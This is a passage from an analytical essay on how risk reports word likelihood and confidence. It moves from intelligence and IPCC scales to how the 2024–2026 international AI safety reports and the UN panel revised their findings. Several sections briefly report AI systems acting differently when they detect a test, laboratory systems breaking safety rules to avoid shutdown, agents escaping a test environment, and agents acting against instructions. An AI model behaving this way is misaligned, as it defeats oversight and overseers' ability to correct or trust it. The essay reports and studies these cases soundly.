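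A missing name is even weaker evidence of a researcher's views than a signature. LeCun signed the 2015 letter but not the May 2023 statement, and the reason is fairly clear because he has publicly scorned talk of extinction. Most other researchers who didn't sign left no such clue. They may have thought the risk negligible, found the statement too weak, or never received the email.

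## Scales for likelihood and confidence, and how readers understand them

In March 1951 US intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later an official at the State Department asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

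The board had agreed on the wording without agreeing on the risk, much as people with very different estimates could sign the 2023 sentence on extinction. That sentence gave no probability, whereas the board believed it had given one. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled wondering whether the members had only seemed to agree in all 29 estimates they had produced by then. The follow-up estimate, *NIE 29/1* (1951), repeated the phrase "serious possibility".

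Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands, from "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take about 5). They kept "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifying it with words such as "serious" or "distinct". The bands left gaps between them, so some odds, such as a 15 per cent chance, had no word.

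Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table, and others argued that it gave language a bogus precision. He called these opponents the "poets". He admitted they were right that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chooses the word. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate.

Vague wording caused trouble again in 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the planned Bay of Pigs invasion. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), they privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were good.

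### The American scale and the climate scale

US intelligence agencies now have a compulsory version of Kent's table. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to choose likelihood words from a fixed list. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's own list in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

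| US intelligence term (ODNI) | Probability | IPCC term (Mastrandrea and colleagues) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
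| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts call an event with an 85 per cent chance "very likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it "likely". The American ranges meet at their edges, so "unlikely" excludes a 10 per cent chance. Most of the IPCC's ranges are nested, so a reader who sees "unlikely" knows only that the chance is below about a third, and it could be as low as one in a million.

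Britain's Defence Intelligence had a third scale. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that the British scale differed from the American one on every phrase. It also had gaps, for example between 85 and 90 per cent.

Neither scale in the table is much use for very rare disasters. The American scale stops at 1 per cent. The IPCC's lowest term covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent, so it applies equally to a 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe and a 1 in 200 million chance.

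### From evidence to likelihood in the IPCC guidance

The 2010 IPCC guidance defines terms for likelihood and confidence and advises authors on how to choose among them. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the discussion begins.

The authors then rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good evidence support the same conclusion. Next they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. If the evidence is limited and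 the agreement low, the authors assign no confidence level and report only the two ratings.

Authors assign a likelihood last, and only if they know enough. Suppose a team is assessing whether a valley will flood more often by 2050. If it has ten years of records and three models with conflicting results, it should report only limited evidence and low agreement. If long records and many models all show more floods but differ widely on how many, the team can state high confidence in an increase without giving the odds of any particular number. If the results are close enough to support a probability, it can write that a doubling is very likely. It should do so only when its confidence in that probability is high or very high, and then it doesn't have to state the confidence separately.

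Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95 per cent, to a word wherever authors have enough information. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The phrase can describe a coin that landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, but not a coin that nobody has examined.

Two other pieces of advice matter for dangers that depend on a chain of events. Authors should judge each link separately, because they may be almost sure that an ice sheet's collapse would flood coastal cities but have little idea whether the sheet will collapse. They should also consider stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, because people react worse to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving.

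### What readers take the words to mean

Defining likelihood terms does little good if readers attach their own meanings to them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60 per cent of them students. Each participant read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a best estimate of the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed to fit.

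The participants were in four groups. One had no help, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions for likelihood terms at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside the likelihood term in every sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one within it.

When the sentences had no numbers, 53 per cent of the best estimates fell outside the IPCC's ranges, compared with 41 per cent when numbers appeared beside the words. The table alone helped only slightly. Most of the wrong estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent, when the IPCC meant more than 90. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33 per cent without numbers and 17 per cent with them, both above the IPCC's limit of 10.

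Some of the errors on the "unlikely" phrases may come from double negatives. To have enough examples of each phrase, the researchers reversed four of the IPCC's sentences, and some became hard to follow. In one, participants read that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* continue to become more frequent. The sentences with "likely" and "very likely" did not have this problem, yet readers' estimates for those were also too close to 50%. Participants' attitudes to climate change did not consistently affect how they read the words, so distrust of the IPCC is a poor explanation.

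A much larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), had the same result. It used 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and almost 11,000 people gave valid responses (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Participants read eight sentences and were randomly assigned to see either the IPCC's usual format with its table or a format with numbers beside the words. In every sample, people interpreted the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and the numbers reduced the error.

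The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which should matter to anyone writing reports that governments will read in translation. *Lost in translation?* compared members of the public in Britain and China and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions, and varied more from person to person, than the British readers' did.

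Ho and colleagues used data from the same international survey to examine whether the IPCC had put the boundaries of its likelihood terms in the wrong places. In the British and Australian samples, only 27 and 25 per cent of best estimates matched the IPCC's ranges, even though participants had the table in front of them. They then drew new boundaries based on what American participants ordinarily meant by the words. "Very likely" now began at 65 or 75 per cent, depending on the method, and the share of matching estimates rose to between 40 and 50 per cent.

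Some of that gain arises only because a range of 25 or 35 points includes more answers than a range of 10. Wider ranges are also less precise, so a panel that means 95 per cent would have to use a word that also covers 75. Putting the number beside the word avoids this, and Budescu recommended doing that as well as moving the boundaries.

The IPCC amended its guidelines partly because of the 2009 experiment, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*. But the 2010 guidance kept the old boundaries for "likely" and "very likely". Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) noted that the summaries for policymakers still gave the numbers in a footnote, and quoted Budescu calling the IPCC "slow in adjusting".

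The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading about the climate. Ministers' advisers may interpret the terms more accurately, and readers could make different mistakes with AI findings. But vaguely defined events probably cause confusion in both fields. When the IPCC called "a large abrupt transition" in an ocean current very unlikely, readers could disagree about what counts as large and abrupt as well as about the odds. Budescu and colleagues concluded in 2009 that authors should define an event precisely before giving its probability. That same year, the AAAI panel attached "low likelihood" to outcomes it had not defined.

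### How much accuracy the words lose

Kent's opponents had also complained that numbers suggest a precision the analyst doesn't have. Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

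Friedman and colleagues gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded the forecasts to the middle of a few broad bins, as if the forecasters had used words instead of numbers, and scored them again.

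If someone gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast's squared error is 0.0004. On a scale with only three equal bins, the forecast becomes 16.7 per cent, the midpoint of the lowest bin, and the squared error rises to 0.028, about 70 times as large.

| Forecasts rounded into | Matching vocabulary | Median rise in error, all forecasters | Median rise in error, best 2 per cent |
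|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal bins | The ODNI scale | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bins | An alternative seven-word scale | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three bins | Low, moderate and high confidence | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two bins | "We judge", "we assess" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The percentages for the best forecasters are so large partly because their errors were very small to begin with. Seven well-chosen terms, like those in the ODNI scale, preserve nearly all the accuracy of the numbers, and most of the loss of accuracy comes from using only two or three. A bare "could" is worse than any row in the table because it doesn't place the event above or below 50 per cent. Someone who answered 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25, compared with an average of 0.153 for these forecasters.

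The loss from using seven words is small if readers interpret each word as the middle of its official range. The experiments with IPCC sentences suggest that many won't, so the true loss is larger and occurs mainly when people read the words.

The study also has limits when applied to AI. Volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the answer was known, while many findings on AI risk concern years or decades. Precision at the extremes also helped only some people. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14 per cent into a single bin, the best forecasters lost a lot of accuracy. Across all forecasters, average accuracy fell but median accuracy rose slightly, probably because many had been overconfident. An expert with no record of good forecasts may gain little by distinguishing a 2 per cent risk from a 7 per cent one.

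### Confidence in place of likelihood, and uneven use

A likelihood scale doesn't help readers if the report doesn't use it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, published in January 2017, which included a list of likelihood words but used none of them in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers could not tell whether the NSA thought this was less likely or thought the evidence was weaker.

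ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two. This rule prevents some muddled sentences but doesn't help when a report leaves out the likelihood. A National Intelligence University paper attributes part of the difficulty to the directive, which never defined the confidence levels, so agencies had to work out for themselves what "moderate" meant.

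The IPCC's system also leaves room for variation. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that authors could assign different confidence levels to findings with the same ratings for evidence and agreement, and each IPCC working group adds its own more specific guidance. Kent had seen a larger discrepancy among the specialists who interpreted aerial photographs, who used "possible" roughly where he would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain".

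IPCC authors need some freedom in applying the scale because no formula can weigh a good model against a short run of measurements. The guidance asks them to write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. A reader who suspects that two chapters applied the scale differently can then compare the accounts.

### Rare disasters and the "least drama"

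Improbable but very severe dangers fit badly into this procedure. Experts usually have the least evidence about them, so the rules often don't allow authors to assign them a likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues also want authors to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern. An author short of space might therefore leave out a poorly understood disaster, and readers of the summary would not learn that anyone had considered it.

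Kent noticed that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who follows the table has to call it "improbable", which makes it seem negligible. He solved this by using a few more words to describe it.

Authors following the guidance should describe unlikely outcomes with grave consequences, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words, so they are not required to leave these outcomes out. But describing them takes the most work when authors know the least, and busy authors probably do not always do it.

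*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of carbon in frozen ground. Frozen ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and some of it could escape as the ground thaws, speeding up the warming. A 2009 review had found that none of the IPCC's projections included this effect.

Brysse and colleagues argued that such cases reflected a wider habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Accusations of exaggeration may make them more cautious still. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than climate models had predicted.

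The record is more mixed than the phrase suggests. The IPCC's first report predicted too much warming and sea level rise. The IPCC's conclusions on hurricanes were close to those of a separate group of experts, and slightly stronger on one point. Several of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues relied on used overlapping data, and the errors on sea level and melting ice sheets are partly the same error. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they covered a small share of climate projections and that other explanations are possible.

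There is good evidence that the IPCC underestimated sea level rise, but much weaker evidence about why. A model that leaves out a process that raises sea level will give a low figure even if nobody was being cautious. To show that caution was the cause, a researcher would need to find that the authors' private estimates, written down before the discussion as the 2010 guidance suggests, were higher than the published ones.

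Restraint can also be reasonable. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can word findings to avoid false alarms or to avoid missing dangers, and that each choice emphasises different information. A scientist announcing a discovery has good reason to worry more about false alarms, while a government deciding how high to build a sea wall may have more to fear from missing a danger.

The members of the 2009 AAAI panel may have had the habit of understatement that Brysse and colleagues describe, since they found the outside warnings "too alarmist" and published a reassurance without giving their reasons. The organisers of the open letters on AI wanted to raise concern, so there is less reason to suspect them of it. The climate record does not justify raising every expert estimate of a danger, since raising the estimates in the IPCC's first report would have made its forecasts worse.

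## How the international reports of 2024 to 2026 changed their findings

Between May 2024 and July 2026, international groups of scientists published six assessments of AI risk, and Yoshua Bengio chaired or co-chaired the group behind each one. An interim report came first, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, and the second full report in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report that July. The assessments repeatedly cover the same dangers, so readers can compare the findings on each one over time.

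Writers may revise a sentence about a risk even when the risk itself hasn't changed. They may have new evidence, they may want the sentence to cover different systems or outcomes, or they may be putting the same judgement in other words. New evidence gives a minister reason to revise an estimate of the danger, but a change in scope or wording can look just as dramatic.

Loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons appear in every assessment except the November 2025 update, which dealt with safeguards. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) wrote that it was "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms".

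### Loss of control, from "low" to "modest" likelihood

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) divided expert opinion on loss of control into three camps. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The first full report, published eight months later, described the first two camps the same way but changed the third camp's view to "a modest-likelihood risk".

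He did not explain the change from "low" to "modest" or define either word, but "modest" probably means a higher chance. The 2025 summary also had a time limit, "within the next several years", which the 2024 sentence lacked. Adding a time limit can't make an event more likely, so experts who had not changed their minds had no reason to choose a stronger word than "low". Either the third camp had become more worried within eight months, or the writers preferred a different word.

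Bengio reported some new evidence from tests of o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. The tests had found rudimentary forms of several capabilities that a system would need to undermine human control. But they did not measure the opinions of the third camp, and he cited no survey of those opinions, so the change from "low" to "modest" looks mostly stylistic.

In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio wrote that if AI progress is "extremely rapid", it is "impossible to rule out" that systems will gain the capabilities needed for loss of control in the next several years. If progress is slower, he wrote, this is "unlikely". This forecast is more useful because it gives a condition, a time limit and a likelihood. It doesn't give the probability of extremely rapid progress, because Bengio considered slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all compatible with the evidence.

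The chance that the capabilities will appear depends heavily on how likely extremely rapid progress is. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of appearing if progress is extremely rapid and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance is then 9.5 per cent if extremely rapid progress is 10 per cent likely, and 27.5 per cent if it is 50 per cent likely.

The first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) replaced the heading "Loss of control" with "Monitoring and controllability" and did not mention the three camps. It described early research in which AI systems recognised that they were in a test and changed their behaviour, which "potentially raises the risk of users, AI companies, or other actors losing control". Both the evidence and the scope were new, because a user losing control of one system is a much smaller matter than a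 society losing control.

All three full-length reports from 2024 to 2026 said, in almost the same words, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement depends largely on tests, which became less trustworthy over the period. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become "more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment", so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected". Readers should therefore have had less confidence in the 2026 judgement than in the 2024 one, but they could not tell this from the wording.

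| Edition | Verb and hedge | Evidence named | Disagreement stated | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Current AI "lacks the capabilities" | "Only limited research" | "Implausible", "likely" or "low-likelihood" | |
| First report, January 2025 | Current AI "lacks the capabilities" | Tests showing "modest" advances | "Implausible", "likely" or "modest-likelihood" | Style, some evidence |
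| Key update, October 2025 | "Potentially raises the risk" | "Some preliminary research", mostly in laboratories | None, only "significant uncertainty" | Evidence and scope |
| Second report, February 2026 | Current systems "lack the capabilities" | Tests that some models can recognise | Which capabilities would be enough | Evidence and scope |
| UN panel, July 2026 | "No scientific guarantees" that agents will obey | Accumulating cases, some in laboratories | None in the summary | Evidence, scope and style |

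### Biological weapons, from "no strong evidence" to "could not rule out"

In May 2024 Bengio wrote, about biological weapons, that there was "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk". The few available studies had not clearly shown that AI helped malicious people more than the internet did. He added that future large-scale threats were "hard to rule out". He left out chemical weapons because there was too little scientific work on them.

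By January 2025 Bengio had widened the scope to include chemical weapons, and wrote of "growing evidence" that AI was "lowering some barriers" to biological and chemical weapons. The new evidence included a test of o1, after which OpenAI raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

The summary and the chapter seem to describe the same test but give different impressions of the result. The summary says the system "sometimes performed better than human experts", while the chapter says assessors preferred the system's written plans to those of people with doctorates 72 per cent of the time. Few readers would guess such a high rate from the word "sometimes". The chapter also mentions an important limit, that OpenAI had not tested whether the model was useful to novices.

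The October update is inconsistent in a different way. In the box of key information, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". In the section on biology, they wrote that AI systems "could soon assist" people to develop biological weapons, and that the evidence was "limited and contested". The box therefore describes as already happening what the section describes as possible. The section's wording is also weaker than that of the January report, but the writers had more evidence by October, so the softer verb is not a reason for reassurance.

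Much of that evidence came from AI companies. Bengio had kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to submit evidence for the next one. The writers put an asterisk beside each reference that comes mainly from a company. In October, all five references for the sentence on how AI might help with biological weapons had asterisks. Companies know most about their own models, but Bengio warned in the January report that economic incentives may bias the evidence they collect.

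In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues also reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices. A single set of results can support both this phrase and "no strong evidence", even though the two sound like opposites.

Suppose 20 novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise with an AI model and 20 others attempt it with only the internet. Six succeed in the first group and four in the second, a difference of 10 percentage points. With so few people, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 points worse with AI to 37 points better. The researchers could truthfully report both that they found no strong evidence that AI helps and that they can't rule out a large benefit.

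Bengio had touched on this problem in a 2024 footnote, which questioned whether statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk. The move from one phrase to the other therefore reflected both new evidence and a change in the burden of proof. Models had improved and companies had added safeguards, but adding safeguards is a precaution and doesn't prove that a model would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic added them to Claude 4 Opus although it had been unable to establish that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold.

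The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed biotechnology with fraud, disinformation and other fields in which AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm. The panel's mandate excludes military uses, which partly explains the word "private". Because the fields share one list, the same "may" covers both fraud, which is common, and biological attack, for which the evidence is limited.

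| Edition | Verb and hedge | Evidence named | Disagreement stated | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "No strong evidence" of a current risk | "Limited studies" | "Some experts" are concerned | |
| First report, January 2025 | "Lowering some barriers" | "Growing evidence", including company tests | None, but real-world impact "remains unclear" | Evidence and scope |
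| Key update, October 2025 | "Could soon assist" | "Preliminary evaluations" | "Significant debate" | Evidence and style |
| Second report, February 2026 | "Could not rule out" | Company tests before release | None in the list of developments | Evidence and style |
| UN panel, July 2026 | "May allow novice private actors" | None in the summary | None in the summary | Scope and style |

### Cyberattack, from tests to recorded attacks

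New evidence explains most of the changes in the findings on cyberattacks. In May 2024, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI said that AI "could uplift the cyber expertise of individuals", but that there was "not yet any substantial evidence" that it could automate sophisticated tasks. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said that attackers "are beginning to use" AI, with "growing but currently limited risks". On one set of tests, an OpenAI model released in May 2024 had detected 21 per cent of software flaws, and another released that September had detected 79 per cent.

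The reports stopped hedging about the use of AI in cyberattacks as cases accumulated. By October 2025, AI companies were reporting that criminals and state-linked groups were using their models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that more evidence had emerged of AI in "real-world cyberattacks", and in July the UN panel treated such use as documented fact.

However, the 2024 finding was about AI carrying out sophisticated tasks by itself, while most of the later ones were about people using AI as an assistant. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues still saw "significant weaknesses" in the ability of AI systems to complete a whole attack without human guidance. The writers had mainly added a finding about assistance, though someone who read only the headline sentences might think they had reversed their view of automation.

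The only probability in the October update's discussion of risks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyber offence more effective and efficient. The figure is labelled "confidence", but by the usual distinction it is a likelihood. Any gain in efficiency would fulfil the prediction, whether attacks became 1 per cent or 90 per cent cheaper, so a figure near 100 per cent was easy to justify.

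| Edition | Verb and hedge | Evidence named | Disagreement stated | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "Could uplift" people's skills | Tests on basic tasks | None | |
| First report, January 2025 | "Are beginning to use" | Tests, a competition, reports on state-backed groups | None, but effect on defence "remains unclear" | Evidence |
| Key update, October 2025 | "Will almost certainly" make attacks more effective | A UK agency's forecast, company and police reports | None, but effect on defence "currently unclear" | Evidence and style |
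| Second report, February 2026 | "Are using AI tools to assist" | "Security analyses by AI companies" | None in the list of developments | Evidence |
| UN panel, July 2026 | "Have been documented using AI systems" | Recorded cases, with no source in the summary | None in the summary | Style |

### No fixed scale

None of these reports opens with a table of likelihood or confidence terms like the IPCC's. They use "likely", "unlikely" and "modest-likelihood" without numerical ranges, and they grade evidence without ranking the grades. The interim report found no "strong" evidence of a current biological risk and no "substantial" evidence of automated cyberattack, so a reader can't tell which of the two was judged better supported.

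He did not discuss the choice of a scale in his introductions, but he did explain in 2024 and again in 2025 that the report in many cases "does not put forward confident views" because scientific consensus was "still being forged". In 2024 he added that researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control.

These are good reasons not to print percentages, but they don't justify omitting a confidence scale, because the IPCC's guidance lets authors report limited evidence and low agreement without giving a likelihood. Such a scale is most useful when experts know little. It would have shown readers whether the evidence on biological weapons had gone from "limited" to "medium" between editions or only the wording had changed.

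The interim report's glossary defines an AI risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Most of the findings on the three dangers cover only one of these. The 2026 report went some way towards supplying the other. According to Bengio's foreword, it uses new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to give "more specific scenarios and forecasts" despite the uncertainty.

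The reports' measurements can be as hard to compare as their adjectives. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems succeeded half the time on some coding tasks that take people over two hours. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete" some tasks that take people about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" presumably means a success rate well above half, so the lower figure probably reflects a stricter standard rather than a decline in ability.

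### A late note, key updates and thematic briefs

The January 2025 report covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on several of the hardest programming and reasoning tests. Bengio added a note in his own name near the front rather than reopen the text, which 96 experts had worked on. He wrote that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach.

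Bengio asked people to read all the risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". This was honest and quick, and it kept his view separate from the group's. But readers had to correct the assessments themselves, knowing that some risks might be higher than the text suggested but not by how much. Bengio wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks.

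The chapters on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons have footnotes citing Bengio's note on the o3 results. The chapter on loss of control has none, although Bengio named loss of control among the risks that those results might affect. Readers who opened the report at that chapter could have missed the correction.

The key updates did more to keep the report's findings current. "Significant changes can occur on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks," Bengio wrote in the first update, which came out nine months after the full report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer, gave the example of models that reason step by step. These models were new and their implications uncertain when the full report appeared, but by October millions of people used them every day.

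The second update followed on 25 November, within six weeks of the first, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). No third update appeared before the next full report. The Australian government still counted two on a page revised in June 2026, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025).

When a short update omits a finding, readers can't tell whether the writers checked it and found nothing to change or didn't look at it. In October Bengio and colleagues covered only "selected risk areas where significant new evidence has emerged", and they did not list the January sentences they were replacing. A reader in late 2025 therefore could not tell whether "modest-likelihood" was still a fair description of the third of the three camps on loss of control.

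The UN panel plans to update its report "progressively throughout the year, with thematic briefs addressing developments as they arise". A brief on one subject is easier to agree on than a whole report, and the panel can publish it soon after an event. The need for such a brief arose about three weeks after the preliminary report, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment.

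On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had "acted in unacceptably dangerous ways, against instructions". He also described agents that had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". This is a much stronger finding than the one in the panel's July summary, which mentioned laboratory systems that broke safety rules to avoid a shutdown. But it is Bengio's own finding, and the speech doesn't show whether the other 39 members of the panel would agree.

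### The evidence dilemma

Faster publication doesn't help if the evidence itself comes too late, a problem Bengio called the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. A government that acts on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary", but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be unprepared or even no longer able to limit the harm. As an example of how quickly a problem can appear, he cited cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of suitable AI tools becoming available.

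The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if researchers take a year to test a system and publish the results, the newest systems will by then handle tasks three to eight times as long. The results may be accurate for the system tested, but that system will be much weaker than those on sale when the results are published.

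The dilemma explains many of the hedges in these reports. Textbook writers can leave out a preliminary result until other laboratories have repeated it, but writers who advise governments on a fast-moving danger have reason to include it at once, with words such as "preliminary" and "under certain circumstances". A hedge in these reports often means that the evidence is early, but readers used to settled science may take it to mean that the danger is small.

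The possibility that proof of danger will come too late also helps to explain the move from "no strong evidence" to "could not rule out", because a government then needs to know whether anyone has shown that a system is safe. Bengio noted that some risk management frameworks already require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

If missing evidence never counts against acting, people could use this argument to support action against any danger they can imagine. Bengio guarded against this in 2025 by giving the harm of acting too early as much weight as the harm of waiting. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still included both, but described the first more narrowly, as "entrenching ineffective interventions". The UN panel wrote that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late", without mentioning that early action can go wrong.

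The dilemma is also more serious for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks happen often and vary in size, so evidence builds up from small cases while governments can still respond, and the reports dropped their hedges about them within two years. An engineered pandemic or an irreversible loss of control might have few smaller precedents, so the hedges about those dangers could remain until one of them happens.

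### "No scientific guarantees" and "may lead to catastrophic outcomes"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stated that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a claim about what scientists can guarantee, so it could be true whether agents violated half of their instructions or one in a billion. The panel did not specify whether a guarantee would mean a mathematical proof or a very low measured failure rate.

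Hardly any complex technology can be guaranteed never to fail. Regulators approve airliners because engineers can show how rarely the critical parts fail. The panel's finding is important if it meant that no one can yet do the same for AI agents, but trivial if it meant only that no one can promise they will work perfectly.

The second half of the panel's sentence, "evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them", is more informative than the first. The first half, that there is no guarantee, adds little because a single confirmed case is enough to show it. Someone could challenge the second half by showing that the recorded cases were errors, or that the agents had misread ambiguous instructions.

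But "accumulating" describes a total of past cases, which never falls, so a reader needs the rate to tell whether the problem is getting worse. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in one year and break their instructions in 2 of every 1,000, which makes 2,000 cases. The next year they carry out ten million tasks and break their instructions in 1 of every 1,000, which makes 10,000 new cases. Evidence has accumulated five times as fast, although the rate has halved.

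The press release used stronger wording than the panel's report. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said in the release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", by itself or in the hands of malicious users. The panel's sentence about guarantees covers failures as minor as an agent deleting a file it was told to keep, while Bengio's is about catastrophe. His statement also includes catastrophes that people cause on purpose, which no science could rule out for any powerful tool.

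In another sentence, the panel itself warned that AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing their risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The sentence gives no size, date or probability for those outcomes, but it does name a cause, so researchers could measure whether the gap is growing. For instance, they could test each year how often the best safeguards fail on the newest models.

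The warning is about what could happen while the gap is open, so evidence that the gap had closed would count against the panel's description of the world but not against the warning. Twenty years of a wide gap without a catastrophe would make a high probability of one hard to defend, but would not refute the warning. It would be false only if the gap could not lead to a catastrophe, which nobody has shown.

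A defender of the panel could answer that the panel meant both sentences to tell governments what they can't rely on. That is useful to a government that requires developers to prove their systems safe, because it can withhold approval when proof is lacking. The sentences are much less useful to a government that acts only on proof of danger, because it needs to know how likely the harm is, and they are compatible with almost any likelihood.

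## How panels recorded disagreement

The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in a disclaimer near the front of its July 2026 report that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel's mandate is to document disagreements among scientists as well as consensus, but in its summary it mentions no disagreements about loss of control, cyberattack or biological weapons.

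A disclaimer that covers a whole report does little to show how many members reject any one finding. Suppose each of 40 members rejects two of a report's 50 findings, for 80 rejections in total. If the rejections are spread evenly across the report, each finding has one or two opponents, but if they are split evenly among only four findings, half the panel rejects each of those four. Either way, every member agrees with 96 per cent of the findings, so the panel could fairly describe its agreement as "broad".

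### What happens to a member who disagrees

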